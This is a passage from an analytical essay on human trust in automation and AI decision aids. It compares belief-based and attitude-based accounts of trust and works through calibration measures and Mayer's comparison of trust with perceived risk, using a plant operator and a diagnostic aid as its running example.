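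Trust and use were only weakly related in the replication, with a correlation of 0.31, so differences in trust account for about a tenth of the variation in use. Even this weak relationship is less certain than it appears, because the calculation treats 324 ratings from nine people as independent.

### Where trust departs from the evidence

Some changes in trust look irrational but are what we would expect from a reasonable belief. For example, failures reduce trust more than successes increase it. Suppose an operator has seen an aid get nine out of ten alarms right and estimates its accuracy from that record. One more success would raise her estimate from 90 to 91 percent, but a failure would lower it to 82 percent.

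Yang and colleagues found the same asymmetry in an experiment with 75 people. Participants looked at 150 pictures, then tried to pick the one they had seen from each of 40 pairs. After making a first choice, they saw the recommendation of an automated aid, which was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time depending on the group. They then made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid.

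A correct recommendation raised trust more when the participant's own first choice had been wrong. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a contrast effect, a bias in which people judge one thing by comparison with another. But the effect might be reasonable, because a pair the participant got wrong was probably harder than average, and success on a hard case is better evidence of competence than success on an easy one.

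They also found that a wrong recommendation reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong, which is harder to defend because the aid had made the same mistake either way. Perhaps participants who had overruled the aid paid less attention to its error, since the feedback covered only their own answer. If that isn't the reason, participants seem to have blamed the aid for the bad result, as they might blame a person, instead of just revising their estimate of its accuracy.

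Lee and Moray's equation also implies that the effect of a single fault on trust nearly disappears within about five trials, however large the fault was. This makes sense if someone has repaired the pump, but if the same fault could recur at any time, an operator who went by the evidence would remain a little more cautious.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, explain such patterns by separating trust from belief. In their model, an operator's belief about what the automation can do moves toward what she observes, and her trust then moves toward her belief:

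trust(n) = (1 − s) × trust(n−1) + s × belief(n) + random variation

The number *s* sets how quickly trust adjusts to changes in belief. If *s* is 0.2 and the operator's belief drops from 8 to 4 after a serious failure, her trust falls only to 7.2 at the next step and then to 6.6. For a while she trusts the automation much more than she thinks it deserves. Hardin could not describe her this way, because he holds that trust is the belief itself. Keren could say that the excess trust is only a habit of relying on the machine.

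Belief doesn't always follow evidence in the model either. An operator can see how well some controllers work only while they are running. If she switches one of these off, she learns nothing more about it, and her belief drifts back toward her initial opinion. Someone who began with a low opinion of a good controller might never use it long enough to find out she was wrong.

Muir's questionnaire could show whether trust lags behind belief, because operators rated both the pump's competence and their trust after every run. If there is a lag, an operator's trust should depend partly on how competent she thought the pump was on earlier runs, even after controlling for her current opinion. This test works only if operators distinguish between the two questions, and the replications give some reason to doubt that they do.

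## Lee and See's model and the beliefs behind trust factors

Lee and See separated trust from belief in *Trust in automation* in 2004, two years before Gao and Lee published their equations. Their review is about what goes wrong when people rely on machines too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, for example, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

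Lee and See explain both mistakes with a chain borrowed from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. In the case of the diagnostic aid, the operator starts with information, such as the aid's display, its manual and what colleagues say about it, and uses it to form beliefs, for instance that the aid is usually right about valves. These beliefs produce trust, which is an attitude, meaning an evaluation that involves feeling. Her trust contributes to an intention to follow the diagnosis, and if nothing prevents her, she opens the bypass. She then learns more about the aid from what happens next.

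Her workload, her confidence in her own diagnosis, the effort of using the aid and the risk she perceives also affect what she intends to do. She may follow a doubtful diagnosis to learn how the aid behaves. Even if she intends to use the aid, she may run out of time or set it up wrongly.

An operator who ignores a diagnostic aid can still see whether it was right, but one who has switched off an automatic controller can't find out how it would have performed. Undeserved distrust should therefore be easier to correct when the system only gives advice.

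### An attitude that rests on beliefs

The most cited definition of trust between people comes from the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995). They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on an expectation about what that party will do. In the chain, a willingness is an intention. Lee and See avoid this definition because an operator might be willing to depend on the aid only because she is exhausted, and a researcher would then mistake the effect of her workload for trust. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024), suggest that automation researchers also prefer the word "attitude" because theories of how people come to accept new technology already used it.

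Lee and See also deny that trust is a belief, holding that it affects reliance "as an attitude rather than as a belief, intention, or behavior". This contradicts Hardin's view that trusting someone is the same as believing they are trustworthy. It is compatible with Keren's weaker view that trust involves a belief, but doesn't establish it. When Lee and See write that beliefs underlie trust, they mean that beliefs normally produce it, whereas Keren means that trust can't exist without a belief. A person can remain fond of a restaurant long after she stops believing the food is good. If trust is like fondness, an operator could keep trusting an aid after losing the belief that first led her to trust it.

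However, trust looks less like fondness in Lee and See's own definition, an "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome. An attitude *that* something will happen is most obviously an expectation, which is enough to meet Dormandy's weak requirement. A mere hope wouldn't be enough for trust, because an operator can hope the aid will help while thinking it probably won't. A belief theorist could therefore say that Lee and See have put something very like a belief back into trust. Lee and See could reply that trust also includes a feeling, but Keren could accept that too.

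Questionnaires often can't show whether trust differs from belief, because they don't measure the two separately. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish perceived trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour, but point out that common trust scales include questions such as whether ChatGPT is reliable. The answer expresses a belief about the system, but researchers who use these scales count it as part of the person's trust.

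Some studies measure trust and beliefs about trustworthiness separately. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, combined 592 results from 104 articles published up to April 2023. After correcting for measurement error, the correlation between trust in an AI system and belief in its ability was 0.70. Beliefs about ability therefore account for about half of the variation in trust. The other half might come from other beliefs or from something that isn't a belief.

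Some evidence also supports the order of the chain. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) combined 40 studies in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* and found that people's expectations about a system's usefulness and performance influenced acceptance through trust and attitudes, which predicted the intention to use it. But in this kind of statistical model, researchers choose the order and then check whether the data fit it, so the same data might fit another order.

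If the chain is right, a system's performance should also have less influence on each later step, because additional factors affect each step. In Yu's figures, the correlation between performance and trust falls from 0.28 when trust is measured as an attitude to 0.23 as an intention and 0.14 as behaviour, though a formal test found no significant effect of the type of measure. Older people reported slightly less trust than younger people but showed slightly more in their behaviour, so a researcher who treated reports and behaviour as measures of the same thing would struggle to say whether age raises or lowers trust.

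### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds. *Performance* is what the automation does, including how reliably it has worked so far. *Process* is how it works, especially whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

They match these with the three qualities that, according to Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, make a person seem trustworthy. *Ability* is the set of skills that lets someone do well in a particular area. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. *Benevolence* is wanting to do the truster good, apart from any selfish motive. The table applies both lists to the diagnostic aid.

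| Quality of a person | What the operator might believe about the aid | Quality of automation | What the operator might believe about the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | It can tell a stuck valve from a failed pump | Performance | It named the right cause for 36 of the last 40 alarms |
| Integrity | It reports a serious fault even when a shutdown would be expensive | Process | It uses the sensor readings that matter for this kind of alarm |
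| Benevolence | It puts the operators' safety first | Purpose | Its vendor designed it to diagnose cooling faults like this one |

The match is good for ability but weaker lower down the table. An operator may distrust an aid because she knows its purpose is to prevent unnecessary shutdowns, so a correct belief about purpose need not be a belief in anyone's benevolence. Lee and See recognize that automation has no intentions of its own and say it embodies its designers' intentions. The operator's belief about benevolence would then be about the vendor, as Nickel's account of blame also suggests.

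One kind of belief can support another. For example, an operator who knows which readings the aid uses can predict which faults it will confuse. Lee and See expect trust with several bases to be more robust than trust with only one. If the aid starts making errors, an operator who knows only its record has little information to explain them, but one who also understands how the aid works may be able to tell that a single sensor was at fault.

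This also lets Lee and See explain Muir and Moray's finding that operators' trust in the pump depended at first on faith. The operators had read what the pump was for before they saw it work, so they could form beliefs about its purpose immediately but needed experience to form beliefs about its performance. On this view, the three kinds of belief can form in any order, and trust develops from whatever information operators get first.

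Beliefs about ability seem to matter most for trust in AI. In Yu's analysis, trust correlated at 0.70 with perceived ability, but only at 0.27 with perceived benevolence and 0.20 with perceived integrity. The ability figure may be somewhat inflated, since people who have just rated a system as capable may want to seem consistent when they rate their trust in it.

The other beliefs still have some effect. In the studies in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, participants reported more trust in AI applications when these were described as high in performance, and also when they were described as high in integrity. Everett and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 AI systems in which performance was a better indicator than morality of trust in Google Maps, but morality was the better indicator for autonomous killer drones. The diagnostic aid is presumably closer to Google Maps, unless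 the operator suspects that its vendor designed it to put production ahead of her interests.

### Three routes to trust

An operator can arrive at trust in different ways from the same information. On the *analytic* route, she works out what to expect from the aid, for example by counting its successes on similar alarms. Lee and See cite Hardin as an example of this approach. They think it gives a useful standard for how much people ought to trust but overestimates how much people calculate, since experts rarely compare all their options consciously.

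On the *analogical* route, the operator places the aid in a category and trusts it as she trusts other members of that category. She may trust it because it comes from the same company as a reliable alarm system, or because it meets an industry standard. Reputation and gossip work the same way. People tend to respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but in one experiment that Lee and See describe, gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect. This kind of trust is fragile in unusual situations, because what is normally true of the category may no longer hold.

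In the *affective* route, feelings influence an operator's trust. She may become uneasy when the aid behaves unexpectedly, before she can say what is wrong. Lee and See think feelings influence people's reasoning about trust more than reasoning influences their feelings. They quote a worker who used to judge a boiler by its sounds and the colour of its fire, and felt uncomfortable when computers took those signs away.

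The analytic and analogical routes fit the belief-based account because both end in a belief about the aid, even if gossip is poor evidence for it. The affective route fits less obviously, but feelings can also follow evidence. Lee and See describe a gambling experiment in which some choices risked large losses. Healthy participants began to avoid the risky choices, and to sweat slightly when about to make one, before they explicitly recognized the risk. Patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes did much worse.

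The healthy participants seem to have distrusted the risky choices for good reasons without believing they were risky. If distrust can work like this, trust probably can too. A belief theorist could answer that the participants already believed the choices were risky but couldn't yet put it into words. That is possible, but it makes the belief account harder to test, because researchers mostly find out what operators believe by asking them.

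### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use several measures of how well trust matches what a system can do. They are easiest to illustrate if we treat the operator's trust as the percentage of the time she expects the aid to be right.

*Calibration* is how closely an operator's trust matches the aid's capability. If the aid is right about 90 percent of alarms and she expects 90 percent, her trust is well calibrated. She overtrusts the aid if she expects 98 percent and undertrusts it if she expects 70 percent.

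*Resolution* is how finely her trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose she works with three aids that are right 60, 75 and 90 percent of the time, and she expects them to be right 74, 75 and 76 percent of the time. Her average expectation is correct, but a 30-point difference in capability produces only a 2-point difference in her trust, so she will treat the worst aid almost the same as the best one.

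*Functional specificity* is how much an operator's trust distinguishes between a system's parts or tasks. Suppose 80 percent of alarms come from valves and 20 percent from pumps, and the aid is right about 95 percent of the valve alarms but only 55 percent of the pump alarms. Overall, it is right about 87 percent of alarms. An operator who expects 87 percent accuracy for every alarm is calibrated to the aid as a whole, but she overestimates its accuracy on pump alarms by 32 percentage points.

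*Temporal specificity* is how quickly an operator's trust follows changes in the aid's capability. Suppose a drifting sensor reduces the aid's accuracy from 90 to 60 percent, and the operator judges the aid by its last 100 alarms. After 20 alarms with the bad sensor, she will still expect it to be right about 84 percent of the time. If she looked only at the last 20, she would expect about 60 percent, but an estimate based on so few alarms would also fluctuate when the aid's accuracy hadn't changed.

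These measures suit the belief-based account better than Lee and See's own view. An estimate that the aid is 87 percent accurate can be too high or too low, but a warm feeling toward the aid can be judged that way only if someone first decides how warm a feeling 87 percent accuracy deserves. Trust ratings on a seven-point scale have the same problem, since no accuracy corresponds to a rating of five. In Simpson's terms, anyone who asks whether trust is calibrated is treating it as a cognitivist does, as something to assess by its truth. The measures require only a degree of confidence, though, not outright belief.

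Good calibration doesn't guarantee good results. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US National Academies committee, cites conflicting findings on whether calibration improves performance, and explains that it doesn't matter when a person and a system perform well and badly in the same situations. If the operator and the aid misdiagnose the same 10 alarms out of 100, she gains nothing by knowing which 10 the aid will get wrong. The report also notes that it can make sense to rely on a system that does a task worse than a person would, if this frees the person for something more important.

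More trust isn't always better. Yu found that trust in AI correlated negatively with performance (−0.38). This figure comes from a small part of the analysis, but it is what one would expect if some of the people who trusted the AI followed it when it was wrong.

### Person, system and context

Researchers have proposed many lists of trust factors. Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir (2015) divide trust into three layers. *Dispositional* trust is a person's tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. *Situational* trust depends on circumstances such as how difficult the task is and how busy the person is. *Learned* trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system, including their experience with it.

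A strong disposition to trust needn't make someone careless. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 percent. But even a small difference in disposition can grow if it leads one operator to try an automatic controller and another to avoid it.

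Later reviews mostly group the factors by whether they belong to the person, the system or the context. Kaplan and colleagues did this for AI in a 2023 meta-analysis of 65 articles, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. All three groups predicted trust, and some of the individual factors were unrelated to how well the AI performed. Yu uses a similar scheme but lists the task separately. The table gives some of the correlations with trust.

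| Group | Factor | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| System | Quality of the information it gives | 0.37 |
| System | Humanlike qualities | 0.32 |
| System | Transparency | 0.26 |
| System | Performance | 0.24 |
| Person | Favourable attitude toward technology | 0.65 |
| Person | General tendency to trust | 0.25 |
| Person | Experience with AI | 0.20 |
| Person | Age | −0.01 |
| Task | Complexity | 0.04 |
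| Task | Risk | 0.03 |
| Context | Social influence | 0.57 |

The largest figure for a personal factor is for a favourable attitude toward technology in general, which isn't very informative because that attitude is already close to trust in AI. According to *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025), Kaplan and colleagues found only small overall effects for personal factors. Risk may still matter despite its low figure, since on Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's account people weigh risk when deciding whether to act on their trust.

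Trust correlates much more strongly with belief in a system's ability (0.70) than with the system's performance (0.24). The belief-based account predicts this difference, because performance can affect an operator's trust only if she notices it and judges it correctly. The comparison is rough because Yu's performance category also includes factors such as how easy people find a system to use.

### Beliefs, evidence and other influences

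Grouping factors by person, system and context shows where they are found but not how they affect trust. An aid's accuracy and its pleasant voice are both features of the system, but only the accuracy is a good reason to trust it. A more useful grouping for testing the belief-based account separates what the operator believes, what gives her evidence for it, and what affects her trust or use of the aid without being evidence.

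The account of trust as belief works well for competence, which is the main thing operators have beliefs about. It explains why perceived ability predicts trust so closely, and why an operator who overestimates an aid trusts it as much as if it were that good.

The aid's track record, explanations of its output and certificates from inspectors can all serve as evidence about its trustworthiness. The account explains why they affect trust and why their effects vary. The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) found a correlation between explanations and trust, but the results differed greatly from study to study. If explanations work as evidence, a good explanation of a bad method should *lower* trust. An operator would trust her aid less, for example, after learning that it can't tell valve faults from pump faults. If explanations raised trust simply by making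 people feel informed, their effect might vary less.

A certificate is evidence of trustworthiness only if the certifier would have refused it to a worse system. Everett and colleagues warn that developers could use labels for "trustworthy" AI to win trust that their systems don't deserve. An operator who trusts an aid because of a worthless label still fits the belief-based account, because she mistakenly believes the label is evidence that the aid is trustworthy.

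Workload can change what operators do even though it is not evidence about the aid. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who monitored reliable automation while doing other tasks often missed its failures, whereas those who only monitored it caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots did no better when they had several tasks. People became substantially better at noticing failures after they were given back manual control for ten minutes. A busy operator may check the automation less because she has less time, even if she believes it is no more trustworthy than before. Her missed failures would then not show overtrust, though some researchers describe them that way. This is consistent with the belief-based account, which is about trust and not everything that affects reliance.

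Mood would be more of a problem if it changed trust itself, but the evidence for this is weak. Yu found a correlation of 0.34 between emotion and trust, but it was not statistically significant and fell to 0.07 without one unusual study.

The evidence on humanlike qualities is stronger, because these qualities correlate with trust about as closely as performance does. Suppose a new version of the aid announces the same diagnoses in a calm human voice, and the operator trusts it more. If the voice makes her think the aid is more competent, her trust has risen because her belief changed, even if it changed for a poor reason. The example would count against the account only if her trust rose while her opinion of the aid stayed the same. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* connects trust with warmth, but *perceived* warmth may itself be a belief, roughly that the agent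 means well.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured emotional trust in a conversational AI separately from trust in its competence. A warm style had almost no effect on emotional trust. Trust in the AI's competence significantly predicted whether people relied on it, but emotional trust didn't. This favours the belief-based account only slightly, because the difference between the two effects on reliance could be due to chance.

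Social influence is harder to explain. Yu defines it as how far someone thinks people who matter to her believe she should use AI, and it correlates with trust at 0.57. This resembles the manager's instruction to rely on the aid, which on Hieronymi's view can't be a reason to trust it. Perhaps the operator assumes her colleagues recommend the aid because it works, in which case their opinion is evidence. Or perhaps people who already trust AI are more likely to think others approve of it. But if pressure alone raises trust, the belief-based account needs to explain how.

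One possible explanation is that beliefs can have causes other than evidence. Everett and colleagues review findings that people's motives affect how they see AI. For example, people are less likely to judge an AI's unfair decision unjust when they benefit from it. Hieronymi can accept this, since people's wishes can influence their beliefs without their noticing. She denies only that people can believe something for reasons they themselves consider irrelevant.

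Suppose that at the end of the operator's shift, the aid reports a stuck valve, which she can fix in minutes. A failed pump would have kept her there all night, and she finds herself trusting the diagnosis more than usual. If she also thinks the aid is more likely to be right, the belief-based account can treat her increased confidence as wishful thinking. But suppose she still gives the diagnosis the same 70 percent chance of being right as before and no longer feels any doubt. Lee and See can say that her trust has increased because her feelings have changed, while a belief theorist would have to say that she trusts the diagnosis no more than before and has only stopped worrying about it.

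## AI decision aids and trust weighed against perceived risk

*A Conceptual Model of Trust, Perceived Risk, and Reliance* (Solberg, Kaarstad and colleagues, 2022), from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), separates how much people trust a decision aid from how much risk they see in using it, and connects both to whether they rely on it. For example, an operator may trust her diagnostic aid equally on Monday and Tuesday, but follow it on Monday and check it on Tuesday because a wrong diagnosis that day could destroy a tank.

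IFE's *Trust in AI*, a short account of the framework, describes how trust can weaken when people doubt that the aid performs reliably, can't see how it works, or have little ability to direct it toward the outcomes they want. The first two correspond to what Lee and See call performance and process. The third is different because an operator who can't tell the aid to consider a pump failure may think it is very good at what it does and still be reluctant to depend on it.

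The risks on IFE's list include exposing sensitive information and leaving a site open to crime, sabotage or attack. Others are personal. People may fear that the system will make them redundant, or that they will lose important skills or tasks they find meaningful.

These personal risks are a good reason to separate risk from trust, because they don't depend on the aid being wrong. An operator who worries about her job has more to fear from a good aid than from a bad one. If her opinion of the aid improves, she may become less willing to use it, and a researcher who inferred her opinion from her behaviour would wrongly conclude that it had worsened.

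The model is a proposal, and Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI Reliance*, group it with other conceptual work that mostly tries to distinguish trust from reliance by drawing on philosophy. *Trusting Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a master's thesis from the Norwegian business school BI, studied one of the links in the model. It gave 192 participants written scenarios and asked what risks they perceived and whether they would rely on an AI decision aid. Some kinds of perceived risk were associated with less reliance. This fits the Norwegian model, but it would also fit almost any model in which people are more cautious when they see more to lose. The thesis also predicted that risks would be more salient to people with a fixed "digital mindset", roughly the belief that one's digital abilities can't change much, but the results didn't support this.

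### Mayer's threshold

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) propose in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* that people compare how much they trust someone with how much risk they perceive, and take the risk only if the trust is greater. For example, a supervisor may let an employee handle an important account, knowing that she will face the consequences if he mishandles it.

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, so trusting the employee carries no risk until the supervisor hands over the account. If she then monitors him closely, they count this as taking less risk, whereas Keren would count it as a sign of missing trust. In their model, two supervisors could trust the same employee equally but treat him differently because one account is worth more than the other.

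The comparison works only if perceived risk excludes the supervisor's doubts about the employee. Otherwise those doubts would count twice, lowering her trust and also raising the perceived risk. Mayer and colleagues therefore define perceived risk as a person's beliefs about likely gains and losses, leaving aside the relationship with the person being trusted.

They don't provide a common scale for trust and perceived risk, though. A supervisor might rate her trust at six out of seven and the risk at five out of seven, but nothing makes a point of trust equal to a point of risk. For a decision aid, probabilities and losses can provide a common scale.

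### What a mistake costs

Suppose that following a wrong diagnosis costs the plant an amount *L*, and that checking a diagnosis costs *c* and always catches an error. The operator believes that the aid is right with probability *p*. If she follows the diagnosis unchecked, her expected loss is (1 − p)L, and if she checks it, she loses c. Relying on the aid unchecked therefore pays when

(1 − p)L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L.

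Suppose an operator loses 5 units by checking an AI aid's advice and believes the aid is right 90 percent of the time. If a mistake means a loss of 20, her expected loss from following the aid without checking is 2, which is less than 5, so she should follow it. If a mistake means a loss of 100, her expected loss is 10, so she should check. With a possible loss of 100, she should skip checking only if she is more than 95 percent sure the aid is right.

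| Cost of a mistake | Expected loss if she follows the aid unchecked (p = 0.9) | How probable a correct diagnosis must be | Unbroken run of correct diagnoses needed as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | more than 0.75 | 11 |
| 100 | 10 | more than 0.95 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 100 | more than 0.995 | 598 |

This gives Mayer's rule an exact form. The operator's trust is p, the perceived risk is 1 − c/L, and she relies on the aid when her trust is greater than the perceived risk. Her belief about the aid affects only p, since the threshold 1 − c/L depends only on the situation.

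No belief about the aid's accuracy is therefore enough to justify relying on it in every situation. The belief that it is right nine times out of ten justifies following it when a mistake would cause a loss of 20, but not when the loss would be 100. Outright belief isn't enough either, because an operator who firmly believes that the valve is stuck may still have good reason to send a colleague to look. If a mistake would cause a smaller loss than the check, she has reason to skip the check however inaccurate she thinks the aid is.

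How sure an operator must be before she relies on an aid therefore depends on what she stands to lose, but none of this refutes the belief-based account.

Higher stakes also call for more evidence. The last column of the table gives the shortest run of correct diagnoses that an aid with exactly the required accuracy would have less than a 5 percent chance of achieving. Eleven in a row are good evidence when a mistake costs 20. When a mistake costs 1,000, the operator needs nearly 600, and they should be diagnoses of the same kind of fault. A plant might run for decades without 600 pump failures, so she may never have enough evidence from the aid's record alone.

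The harm from checking matters as much as the harm from a mistake. Suppose a mistake would do 100 units of harm, but the tank is already near its limit, so waiting ten minutes for a colleague to inspect the valve would do 30 units of harm instead of 5. The operator now needs to be only 70 percent sure that the aid is right. Everyone in the control room would say the situation had become more dangerous, yet she has more reason to open the bypass without checking.

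A poor check is also worth less. If each mistake costs 100 and the aid is 90 percent accurate, a check that catches only half of the aid's errors saves an average of 5, which is what the check costs. An operator who only glances at the sensor readings may catch fewer than half.

The personal risks on IFE's list need another term, because the operator runs them even when the aid is right. Suppose she loses a little of her skill at diagnosis each time she follows the aid unchecked, and she rates this loss at 4. If she rates a mistake at 20 and a check at 5, she would now need to be more than 95 percent sure of the aid, instead of 75 percent, to follow it unchecked. If she rates the loss of skill at 6, even a perfect aid isn't worth following unchecked, and we couldn't tell from her refusal to rely on it what she thinks of its competence.

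### When a decision to trust is appropriate

Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, combine Mayer's rule with Lee and See's account. They think researchers have confused themselves by using "trust" for both an attitude and an intention. A driver may say she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour, but stay on her usual road when it suggests another. She expresses trust as an attitude, but her choice of road shows a lack of trust as an intention.

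In this model, the driver weighs her attitude toward the system, called perceived trustworthiness, against perceived risk. The result is an all-or-nothing intention, meaning that in a given situation she is either willing to depend on the system or not.

Wisniewski and colleagues use "perceived risk" in an unusual sense, to mean how badly a driver expects to fare without the system. In one of their examples, a crash has blocked every lane of the interstate and a state-of-the-art navigation system recommends the next exit. A driver who stays on the interstate will probably be late, so the perceived risk is high. That is a reason to follow the system, whereas in Mayer's rule a high perceived risk is a reason not to rely on it.

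Wisniewski and colleagues base their reading on Mayer's statement that perceived risk excludes considerations about the one trusted. However, Mayer and colleagues also write of "the perceived risk of the trusting behavior", which is the risk of depending on someone rather than of managing alone. The difference matters for questionnaire design because, if operators say that an alarm is very risky, one reading predicts that they will follow the aid more and the other that they will follow it less. It would be better to ask separately how much harm a wrong diagnosis would do and how much effort checking would take.

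Their notion of trustworthiness is also broader than usual because it covers all the gains and losses a person can expect with the system's help. An aid that is right 90 percent of the time therefore becomes less trustworthy when its mistakes cause larger losses. Under the more common definition, the aid remains equally trustworthy and only the stakes change.

The model is most useful for its definition of appropriate trust. Whether someone should use a system depends on how the *actual* prospects with it compare with those without it, and her decision is appropriate if she does what she should. Trust and distrust can therefore each be appropriate or inappropriate. Wisniewski and colleagues prefer this to definitions that only compare what a person thinks of a system with what it can do, such as Lee and See's calibration. A driver might judge an outdated navigation system accurately but still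 wrongly follow it because she underrates her own ability to judge the traffic.

Suppose an AI decision aid is right 90 percent of the time, and checking its answer means a loss of 5. One operator thinks the aid is right only 80 percent of the time. If a mistake means a loss of 20, she expects to lose 4 by following the aid, so she follows it, which is the right decision. A second operator thinks the aid is right 96 percent of the time, which is closer to the truth. But if a mistake means a loss of 100, she also expects to lose 4 by following the aid, so she doesn't check when she should.

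This definition can also conflict with the usual way of counting overreliance, which Eckhardt and colleagues describe as counting every case in which someone follows incorrect advice. If a mistake costs 20, an operator who never checks makes the appropriate decision at every alarm, but she will follow wrong advice about ten times in 100 alarms. Those mistakes cost about 200, while checking every diagnosis would have cost 500. A researcher who counted ten cases of overreliance and recommended more checking would make her worse off.

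The definition is less clear about how to compare the prospects. When Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that the driver shouldn't follow the outdated system, they compare the *most likely* outcomes of each choice. With an aid that is right 90 percent of the time, the most likely outcome of following it is that nothing goes wrong, so this comparison would favor following it however bad a mistake would be. Expected losses are a better guide here, but by that standard aversion to risk can lead a person to an inappropriate decision. An operator who accepts a higher expected loss to make an explosion less likely may care more about avoiding explosions, and it isn't obvious that she is wrong.

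Wisniewski's colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories have since used the model in a study of brain activity. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) had participants watch a simulated algorithm that was right 60 or 90 percent of the time. The participants never had to act on its answers, so the study didn't test whether people weigh trust against risk. Telling people about the algorithm's performance in advance had no effect on their trust ratings, which suggests they judged it mainly by what they saw it do. Stites and colleagues also warn against inferring what someone thinks of a system from reliance alone. Eckhardt and colleagues give the example of a judge who bases a sentence on software she distrusts, perhaps to pass on the responsibility.

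### Operators who don't calculate

Hardly any operator multiplies a probability by a loss while an alarm is sounding. The clinicians interviewed in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* appraised the risk, then looked for reassurance to decide whether to use the model. They wanted it to agree with their own judgement, perform consistently and come with evidence of validation. One participant saw no reason to distrust the model because everything fitted with "my own clinical judgment". Wisniewski and colleagues likewise use their probability distributions to explain the theory, and don't claim that people have anything so detailed in mind.

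This is a good objection to the inequality as a description of how operators think, but not as a standard for their decisions. A plant manager could do the arithmetic in advance and tell operators to check every diagnosis that involves a particular tank. The operators would then make better decisions without calculating anything.

Looking for agreement can also be a sensible shortcut. In the earlier example of an operator who is right 70 percent of the time, a diagnosis that she and the aid reached independently was right about 95.5 percent of the time. If a mistake means a loss of 100, that accuracy is just high enough for her to follow the aid when they agree, but she should check when they disagree, which is roughly what the clinicians were doing.

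However, the shortcut saves very little. It costs an average of 4.7 per alarm, compared with 5 for checking every time, and the 4.7 doesn't include the effort of making her own diagnosis. If a mistake costs only 20, forming her own opinion isn't worthwhile, because the aid is right often enough to follow even when they disagree. The clinicians' judgement may also not have been independent, since they ran the model and studied its explanations while they examined the cases.

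As a description, Mayer's rule requires only that operators become more cautious when more is at stake, not that they estimate p. The thesis from BI suggests that people do this for at least some kinds of risk, but they may still not become cautious enough. An operator with only a general sense that the aid is good can't tell whether it is right 90 or 96 percent of the time. That difference doesn't matter when a mistake means a loss of 20, but when the loss is 100 it determines whether the operator should rely on the aid.

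### Whether trust and risk are separate beliefs

Someone who doubts an aid will think it risky to follow, so trust and perceived risk may be largely the same belief. In a review of research on people and automation, Stuck and Tomlinson distinguish the risk people perceive in a situation from "relational" risk, which is roughly the risk of depending on a particular partner. They report that situational risk affected how people behaved toward automation, while relational risk had a strong negative relationship with trust.

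The worked example shows why relational risk would vary with trust. The expected loss from following the aid is (1 − p)L, where p is the operator's estimate of the aid's accuracy and L is the loss from a mistake. If L is 20 and her estimate falls from 90 to 70 percent, her expected loss rises from 2 to 6. Her answer to a questionnaire item about how risky it would be to follow the aid should therefore change with her trust, even if she clearly distinguishes the aid's accuracy from the loss a mistake would cause. Her answer to a question about how bad a wrong diagnosis would be need not change, because that question concerns only L.

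Surveys give mixed results, possibly for this reason. *Clinicians’ Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence* found that perceived risk had no significant effect on trust in AI but was associated with less AI-driven decision making, as one would expect if clinicians form an opinion of the system and weigh the risk separately. By contrast, *Trust in artificial intelligence and AI-assisted social and civic decision-making*, a survey of young people in Egypt, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, found that perceived risk correlated negatively with both trust and the use of AI in decisions. Both surveys relied on self-reported decisions, so neither shows how people would respond to an actual recommendation.

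*From institutional trust to AI adoption* proposes a different model for AI in Chinese public services, in which perceived risk lowers people's trust in a service instead of being weighed against it. But these risks include opacity and error. A belief that a service makes errors is a belief about its competence, so it should lower trust on almost any account. The model conflicts with Mayer's only if higher stakes alone also reduce trust when the service's competence is held fixed.

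One of Mayer and colleagues' own examples poses a harder problem for them. They say that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but doesn't trust the weather, because he isn't making himself vulnerable to another party. They add that weather forecasters only provide data about the weather and don't control it, so the farmer's opinion of their accuracy affects the risk he perceives. A diagnostic aid is in much the same position, since it reports on the valve but doesn't control it. By this reasoning, the operator's belief in the aid's accuracy would belong under perceived risk, and little would be left to count as trust.

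They could reply that the farmer does depend on the forecasters to forecast well, and that the forecasters can let him down even though the weather can't. This seems the better description of the operator too, because she depends on the aid to name the right cause. But then her belief counts as trust if she is described as relying on the aid, and as part of the risk if she is described as taking a chance on the valve. Under either description, she should open the bypass without checking whenever p is greater than 1 − c/L.

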